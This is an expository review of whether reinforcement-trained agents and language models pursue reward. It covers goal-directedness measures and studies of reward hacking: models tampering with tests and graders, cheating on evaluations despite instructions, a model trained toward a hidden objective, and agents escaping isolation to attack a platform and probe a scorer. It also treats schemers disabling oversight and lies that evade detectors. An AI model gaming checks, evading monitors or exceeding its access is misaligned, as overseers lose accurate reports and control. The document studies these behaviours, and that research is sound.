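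The results depend on which descriptions the test includes. In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, worse than the device description's 64.5. When the goal was allowed to change, it scored 30.3, much better than the device description. Each change of goal lowers the probability, so the agent description can't explain every path simply by changing goals at every step. The set of devices also matters. If it includes every possible program, some of those programs pursue goals themselves, so a device description never has to be much longer than the agent description it replaces.

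Orseau and colleagues also apply the idea informally to the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. The network plays well even without search, by reacting to the position. Describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. An agent description can therefore be better even if the network has no internal representation of reward.

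### How well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the classification of systems as agents or devices with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a policy π by assuming it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random.

The assumed pursuer makes mistakes. In a single decision, it takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to e^(β · U(s, a)), where U(s, a) is the expected utility. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action ever more reliably. In a longer task, the utility of an action includes what the same imperfect pursuer would get afterwards. If π_β is this policy and |A| is the number of actions, the score is

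MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

The sum covers all the decisions in an episode, and E_π is the average over episodes in which π acts. Because the score uses the best β, even a clumsy policy can score above zero.

In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. Eating the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts exactly this rate. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

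The score also depends on what the utility can refer to. If it can refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, just as every policy is optimal for a reward written to fit it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text output would not be very insightful. They avoid the problem by using utilities over the states that actions bring about, and mention penalising complex utilities as an alternative.

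Calculating MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be infeasible in a large one. The score applies only to the situations where someone measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study this problem more generally in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They derive bounds on what we can infer about an agent in an unseen environment from its past behaviour, assuming that a model of the world guides its actions.

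In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject the idea that any such score is objective. In one example, a mouse in a maze without cheese behaves the same whether it is wandering at random or looking for cheese. In another, two mice respond to each other's moves, which can make the calculation intractable. They also ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or merely not to be hungry. They conclude that the measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

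That is a serious objection to treating MEG as a fact about a system on its own, but it matters less for the comparison needed here. A score of zero in the empty maze is correct, because the behaviour there provides no evidence. The question about the cheese is the hardest to answer for trained policies, because getting reward, completing the task and winning the evaluator's approval are also overlapping goals.

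### Regret and prediction

Regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, can be low when reward is a poor guide to what the policy does. For example, suppose a policy always moves right in a game where the coin is on one side and is worth 1 point. The policy's regret and its MEG scores for two goals depend on how often the coin is on the left:

| Levels with the coin on the left | Regret | MEG for seeking the coin | MEG for going right |
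|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the policy earns 99 per cent of the reward, but "goes right" predicts its behaviour better than "it maximises reward" does. The last row looks odd because MEG gives the same score for always missing the coin as for always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

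A clumsy policy, by contrast, moves towards the coin 75 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on. Its regret is always 0.25, which is 25 times the first policy's regret in the second row. But if the coin is on the left in half the levels, its MEG is 0.13 for seeking the coin and 0 for going right. It is worse at getting the coin in familiar levels, but seeking the coin is still the better description of it.

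The 66-step path to the balloon is a more extreme case. With a reward of 1 for arriving and γ = 0.9, a path 30 steps too long gets only 4 per cent of the best possible return. The test still gave odds of about 100,000 to 1 in favour of the agent description, because so few paths reach that balloon. Without discounting, the same path would have zero regret.

Even a policy with no regret can be easier to predict from a goal other than the reward it maximises. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where wind can blow the agent towards a cliff. When any of four squares counted as the goal, the optimal policy had a MEG of 18.9 for the reward it maximised. A utility function that a neural network learned from the policy's behaviour scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real reward did.

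The score also depends on the kind of mistakes MEG assumes. In the same world, a policy that took a random action about one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the real reward, but 26.1 for a learned utility. A likely reason is that MEG assumes mistakes that lose a lot of reward are much rarer than those that lose little, whereas this policy's random actions were as likely to be towards the cliff as in any other direction. A policy can therefore score low for reward because its mistakes don't fit this assumption, even if it pursues reward the rest of the time.

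### Measurements on language models

A language model may fall short of the best return because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't use the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these with the ratio

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of the model's skills − random return)

In one task, a model builds the highest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, with some error each time. With five blocks to choose from, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill, tested separately, is good enough for 17.2 cm, but it builds only 16.6 cm. GD is then 1.6/2.2, or about 0.73. The regret is 0.9 cm, of which 0.3 cm comes from limited skill and 0.6 cm from skill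 the model did not use.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their skills. The models often took too few measurements, and prompts intended to motivate them helped only somewhat. Far more capable models have since replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies. However, it measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt and gives no direct evidence about the reward that developers used in training.

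Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for patterns in a model's mistakes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, find its way to a goal square in small grid worlds. Some of these also contained a key, but no door to open with it. In the worlds with a key, the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts, and 97.2 per cent of its moves were optimal. But 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves went towards the useless key, and it picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts.

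In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of attempts. Both paths are optimal, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one, but an attraction to keys predicts the choice better than chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key in the grid and 75.5 per cent without it, though 100 pairs of attempts are too few to establish such a small difference.

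Some apparent failures to pursue a goal may come from a wrong picture of the world. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This is suggestive, but two of the four moves often lead closer to a goal, so many wrong moves would be optimal even on an unrelated map. Overall, the model's moves also matched the reconstructed map less often than the real one.

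### Turner's objection and how to test it

Turner prefers to reason about learned proxies. He argues that people who claim training selects for reward maximisers have to keep qualifying that claim to account for what data the policy gathered, how it explored, what the network can represent and how hard the task is. After enough qualifications, he says, the claim no longer predicts that the policy will maximise reward even in training.

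The case for the reward description is strongest when nobody knows the mechanism, as with Christiano's prediction of high reward across varied situations. In another online exchange, a participant compared asking whether reward is the target to asking whether training converges. The answer depends on the details and is rarely a plain yes or no.

People who develop training methods keep the ones that produce high returns, so one commenter guessed that an agent trained with Dreamer, a powerful general-purpose method, would look more like a reward maximiser in the cheese maze than Langosco and colleagues' agents did. But if the cheese is always in the same corner during training, maximising the training reward more successfully would not be enough, and the guess could be right only if Dreamer had a different inductive bias.

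Explanations that use proxies can also be trivial, because someone who chooses the proxy after seeing the behaviour can always find one that fits, just as they can always find a reward. Suppose there were 1,024 equally plausible proxies for the policy that always moves right. Picking one afterwards should carry a penalty of a factor of 1,024, or 6.9 on the logarithmic scale that MEG uses. With the coin on the left in 1 per cent of levels, "goes right" gains about 0.056 per level over "seeks the coin", so it needs about 124 levels to offset the penalty. With the coin on the left in half the levels, it needs only ten. A proxy named before the test would not incur this penalty.

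To compare the two descriptions, each side would have to commit itself to a prediction in cases where they differ:

| Test | Reward description predicts | Proxy description predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer reward without the features that accompanied it in training | The policy goes for the reward | The policy ignores it |
| Offer those features without reward | The policy ignores them | The policy goes for the features |
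| Offer two options with equal reward | No particular preference | A preference for the option with more of the features |
| Look at the policy's mistakes | Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones | Mistakes lead towards the features |
| Train longer on the same situations | Behaviour in new situations gets closer to optimal | The policy pursues the proxy more reliably |

A failure in the first test is hard to interpret if the policy could not have detected that reward was available. A robot that cannot detect the test button, or cannot predict its effect, would pass it by under either description. The tester therefore has to show separately that the policy can do both.

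Suppose a robot meets this condition. One description gives a 90 per cent probability that it will press the button, and the other gives 10 per cent. Three independent trials with the same result would shift the odds between the two descriptions by a factor of 729. Ordinary deliveries would not shift the odds, because both descriptions predict the same moves.

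## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the CoinRun agents, language models can recognise a grader, because they were trained on text about graders, software tests, rewards and cheating before reinforcement learning began. Many also write a chain of thought before they act. This gives researchers a record of stated reasons for an action, but those reasons may not have caused it.

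### What pretraining adds

In his 2022 essay, Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He considered a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot tidies up, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so reward makes it better at noticing rubbish and putting it away. In Turner's view, training can't strengthen a thought that never occurs, and early in training the robot has no reason to think that putting rubbish away leads to reward, just as it has no reason to think that tidying leads to blue walls if the room happens to be blue.

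Turner corrected this passage in a 2025 note, accepting that pretraining makes thoughts about reward possible early on. He still considers it an empirical question whether training reinforces them.

A simplified calculation shows why a model's initial behaviour matters. Suppose a model considers how the grader works in 5 per cent of its attempts at coding problems. Those attempts earn the reward 60 per cent of the time, and the others 40 per cent. If developers train the model only on its rewarded attempts, 7.3 per cent of the training examples include thoughts about the grader. If the model reproduces that share and the success rates stay the same, ten such rounds raise the share to 75 per cent. For an agent with no concept of a grader, the share would remain zero.

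Pretraining can also make a model tend to act on what it has read. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* contrasts this with how people learn. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns where the queue leads, but joins it only if they want ice cream. A language model that learns to predict the next letter of a text also learns to write that letter, without needing any further motive.

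In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that training a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking changed how often it reward-hacked. Most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, or about 59 million tokens. The researchers call this large volume of text a key limitation, so the result doesn't show how much effect a few articles in an ordinary pretraining dataset would have.

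In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Human writing depicts both conscientious programmers and students who care only about their grades. If both would produce the answers that training rewards, the reward alone doesn't determine which one the Assistant comes to resemble.

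### A model that learned to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a language model that pursues the reward signal from a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate a response. They first trained the language model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The finished model also exploited the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

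The documents linked the held-out behaviours to the rewarded ones by describing all of them as things reward models like. The description "it does what it believes reward models like" therefore predicted the model's behaviour in cases that its training had not covered. A collection of 47 separate habits would not explain the model's behaviour in those cases. In a further experiment, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it, and three of them identified the objective.

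The model could have learned about the held-out biases only from the documents, so it pursued what it *believed* would earn reward. If a document describes a bias that the actual reward model doesn't have, acting on it earns nothing and may make the answer worse.

In an online discussion of the experiment, one participant thought it contradicted Turner's essay, because the model had come to pursue reward without being told to. Gwern replied that it did not, because Turner's claims were about model-free policy gradients, a class of algorithms that Gwern considered irrelevant. A language model learns to imitate people, who plan and pursue rewards, so Gwern expects it to optimise reward if it is clever and knowledgeable enough. Another participant answered that he was human and would not leave his family to spend his life in an experience machine, an imaginary device that provides any experience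 its user likes.

Turner's account of reinforcement can also explain the result. The documents made it possible for the model to think "what would a reward model like?", and training on the 47 biases strengthened that thought. For other models, Gwern's account implies that enough knowledge and ability should lead to reward seeking in general, while Turner's implies that it depends on which thoughts training strengthens. The experiment can't settle which account is right, because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and dozens of examples of acting on it. It shows that a language model can learn to seek reward in a general way, but not that ordinary training produces such models.

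### When training rewards exploits

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a less artificial case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or its instructions, and trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in real training. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the coding rewards did not require, such as cooperating with malicious users, reasoning about harmful goals and attempting to sabotage code.

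Any policy that found the exploits would be expected to cheat in training, so the cheating doesn't reveal a motive. The wider misbehaviour is harder to explain as reward seeking. A reward seeker might sabotage research that threatened its future rewards, but it gains nothing by helping a malicious stranger. A simpler explanation is the persona selection model, in which rewarding dishonest solutions makes the Assistant more like a character who would give them, and such a character also behaves badly elsewhere.

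When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting, it still learned to hack but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. If the model had simply learned to maximise reward, this permission should have made little difference to its behaviour in unrelated situations.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents read in training could prevent wider misalignment, as instructions that permit cheating can. The researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect test cases. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly, and its instructions included hints about these exploits. The documents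 did not prevent wider misalignment. Reading about cheating in general can thus affect a model differently from being permitted to cheat in the task at hand.

Other experiments measure how far the cheating itself spreads. In an early one, training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on data sets with exploitable rewards made it 2.6 times as likely to hack on data sets it had not seen. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the others more often. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models showed a significant increase only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack.

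The GPT-OSS models had therefore learned something more general than a list of tricks. What they learned could still be a habit, such as looking for weaknesses in tests. New exploits for coding problems don't show whether a model would pursue other kinds of reward. The contrast with Qwen 3 suggests that how far a model generalises depends on what it was like before this training, as it did for the maze agents that preferred shapes or colours.

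A model can even learn to hack its reward before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* introduces a small environment in which models can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the code that checks the answer. The environment records both test results and mathematical correctness, so the reward can be compared with actual success on every attempt. During distillation, a model can pick up hacking even if only 1 per cent of the solutions it learns from contain hacks. The hacking then begins as imitation, although later rewards may make it more frequent.

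### Cheating on tests that give no reward

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented cheating by models from several developers. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a program to calculate an answer quickly. Instead, it wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring code had already calculated, and interfered with the timing.

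These tests don't train the model, so o3 got no reward for its score. METR treats its behaviour as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried this over to similar tasks. Here, "reward hacking" means getting the score without doing the task. A model that does this resembles the reward optimiser in the third reading only if it treats test scores as it would treat reward.

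The rate of cheating varied greatly between tasks. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks, though it may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs, more than 43 times as often. In one of those tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. The RE-Bench tasks were harder, and METR suggests that the higher rate may also be because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea.

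To test whether o3 cheated because it misunderstood what people wanted, METR showed it one of its cheating plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intentions. It answered "no" in ten out of ten trials, though on some other tasks it consistently answered that its actions were acceptable. METR also added instructions to a task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the task involved helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

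On these tasks, o3 was not trying to do what the user wanted. It also didn't seem to be seeking the user's approval, since explicit requests to stop made little difference. It might have been pursuing the automated score, which the requests didn't change, or following a habit from training. METR also thinks models might treat such tasks as games where part of the challenge is to find an unconventional solution. But the people who took the same tests had a financial reason to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. METR notes that these people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

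On a different task, o3 often tried to read the answers to a programming contest when no answers were there. METR counted these attempts as hacking because training might well have instilled them. A habit learned in training would explain them particularly well, but a reward seeker that was mistaken about its environment would do the same thing.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 cheated more than the other models tested, often after being told not to. But the results changed considerably with the wording of the prompt. If a model had a strong and general preference for reward, rewording the prompt without changing the reward should matter less.

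In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated a much more capable OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In some cases, the model obtained information about hidden tests or extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating:

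| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours |
| Neither, by leaving them out | 71 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The figures do show how much a current model's score can overstate its success at completing tasks. If similar tests supplied the reward in training, a model could get close to the maximum return while failing many of the tasks.

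Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its system card, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. These reports don't show why the model cheats. METR's examples could reflect a pursuit of scores or a broad habit of looking for weaknesses in tests, and METR notes that the wording of the tasks can affect how often it cheats.

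A future fall in the recorded rate of cheating would also be ambiguous. Developers can reduce cheating by penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it during training, but METR warned in 2025 that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Suppose an undetected hack scores 1 point, a detected hack scores −1, and an honest attempt averages 0.6. If the monitor catches half of all hacks, hacking averages 0 and honest work scores better. If the model finds a type of hack that the monitor catches only 5 per cent of the time, that hack averages 0.9. Training then favours subtle cheating over honest work, and the recorded rate falls. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and said that it might worry more about a later model that showed much less of it.

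### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym when a large group of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. To pass a task, an agent had to break into a target program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in.

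METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, found that the reason agents gave most often in their chains of thought was to learn about the scorer so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

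This is stronger evidence of score seeking than o3's cheating. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the secret strings without solving their tasks, but they kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. They used the benchmark's published description to work out what such a check might involve and planned how to get past it. A fixed habit of exploiting tests would be unlikely to produce such a long and unfamiliar investigation. An explicit idea of what would count as a pass seems to have guided much of it.

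The agents were wrong about the check. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not implemented it, and the simple form of cheating would have worked. Like the model that learned about reward models from documents, the agents acted on a belief about the scorer rather than on the score they would have received.

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit the idea that each was maximising its own score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments so that others could learn from the results. Greenblatt reports that some deliberately ended their runs for this purpose. Others cooperated on solving tasks in the intended way. An agent that cared only about its own score would not sacrifice it unless it was sure it would fail anyway. The agents may have been pursuing the group's success, or the instructions and norms they gave one another may have shaped their actions.

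Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they worked on ways to conceal their cheating from the scorer. But the investigation covered only about a week of activity, and METR had to rely heavily on AI systems, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI has said that agents had been communicating in similar unauthorised ways in training since May. Training may therefore have strengthened some of this behaviour, so not all of it can be treated as a response to a completely new situation.

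### One cheat, several motives

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety, proposed the behavioural selection model, a way of reasoning about how training shapes a model's behaviour. It starts from "cognitive patterns", parts of a model's computation that influence what it does. For each pattern, one asks which actions it would cause in training and how much those actions would lead training to preserve and strengthen the pattern. The more its actions do this, the more likely the pattern is to influence the model after release.

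A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that would do well by this standard. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. A schemer has some other long-term goal and earns reward so that it will be selected and have the power to pursue that goal later. A kludge is a mixture of motives that happened to work in training, such as passing tests by any means and telling users what they want to hear.

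If each pattern is as successful as possible and there is one best way to behave in training, all three behave identically there. They come apart when circumstances change. Taking reward as what the fitness-seeker wants, the model suggests these differences:

| Situation | Reward seeker | Schemer | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training task with a faulty test | Exploits the test | Exploits the test | Exploits the test |
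| A way of getting reward unlike any in training | Uses it if it can work out how | Uses it if this serves its long-term goal | Is unlikely to pursue it competently |
| A chance to disable human oversight after release | Takes it if this brings more reward | Takes it if this brings lasting power | Has no general reason to take it |

Cheating on coding tests is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would do anything more dangerous. According to the follow-up post, people often miss this distinction when they discuss reward hacking. The post describes a coherent desire for reward as much more worrying than a kludge, because a more capable reward seeker would find new ways to get reward.

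On this classification, the o3 results are compatible with a kludge, and the ExploitGym agents' attempts to reconstruct the scorer are closer to reward seeking. The agents that gave up their own runs don't clearly fit any of the three types. A real model may also contain several of these patterns, with different ones influencing different actions.

The important omissions listed in the follow-up post include cultural change and how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. Reflection may turn out to be the main influence. As for culture, much of what people want comes from their societies, and AI systems that share messages and memories after release could similarly develop motives that training never selected. The exchanges among the ExploitGym agents in 2026 showed an early form of such influence, including norms for dividing up and vetoing work.

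### Learning to hack from honest answers

The behavioural selection model concerns patterns that help to bring about their own selection. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that spread without doing so. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A general solution would fail the wrong test, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for it. With instructions that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost, the model did this 28 per cent of the time.

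The researchers then removed every response that contained such a hack, which left 146 honest solutions. They trained one copy of the model on these solutions with the original instructions, which encouraged hacking, and it hacked less often afterwards. They trained another copy on the same honest solutions but deleted the encouragement to hack from the instructions. This copy hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind.

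The likely explanation is the reasoning in those responses. Half of the chains of thought mentioned the test cases, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. This was a natural response to the original instructions, which told the model to pass the tests. Because those instructions were removed for training, the model learned to reason about passing tests even when the prompt didn't mention it. As this reasoning becomes more frequent, the model may also act on it more often.

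This is a learned habit of attending to tests, which can be explained without assuming that the model seeks reward or tries to finish the task. The training was supervised learning on selected responses, not full reinforcement learning, but it resembles a process that rewards only honest answers. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. But the result shows that a developer could have a perfect test for hacking in final answers and still make hacking more common.

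The size of the effect depended on the model. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, training with the altered instructions still led to more hacking than training with the original ones. Because the effect transferred between models, it is unlikely to have come only from subliminal learning, in which a model passes traits to another model, usually a copy of itself, through data with no visible connection to those traits.

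Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still produce this kind of failure, took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. Oliver Daniels replied in the discussion of the experiment that researchers had long worried about policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons. Another commenter distinguished the claim that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more common from the claim that training strengthens whatever hidden computation produced the answer. The experiment mainly supports the first claim, because the written reasoning was part of the text that the model learned to reproduce. An update could in principle make the same words more likely through a different computation.

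Training only on the final answers would help distinguish these claims. One commenter predicted that the increase in hacking would then disappear, which would mean that the written reasoning had caused it. Azarbal agreed that the experiment would be valuable.

In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues reduce hacking by generating responses under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then training the model on them under instructions that permit or encourage it. Honest responses train the model to be honest even when its instructions allow lying, while dishonest ones train it to lie when it has permission, which is less likely to carry over to ordinary use.

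In one of their experiments, the reward favoured undetected lies. In the data for the reward model, they gave undetected lies a score of 2, truthful responses 1 and detected lies −1, using a lie detector that caught 70 per cent of lies. A lie chosen at random therefore scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.1 on average, which is lower than the score for the truth. But a type of lie that the detector catches less than a third of the time scores higher on average than the truth, and the best policy under these scores is to tell lies that the detector misses.

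With this reward, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 became less deceptive under the altered instructions than under ordinary training, and did better on the measure of what the researchers actually wanted. The reward function and the policy that would have maximised it were the same in both cases, so someone predicting the model's behaviour from the reward alone would have expected no difference. The difference came from which responses the model sampled and which instructions accompanied them in the updates.

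The method can do worse than ordinary training. With a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, training with the altered instructions left the model deceptive in 6.0 per cent of its responses, compared with 4.4 per cent for ordinary training. In several experiments, the method also made models slightly worse at following instructions in general, perhaps because it trains them on responses that don't do what the prompt asks. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues think it may lose its effect in longer training runs if the model starts to behave the same way under both sets of instructions, although they have not seen this happen.
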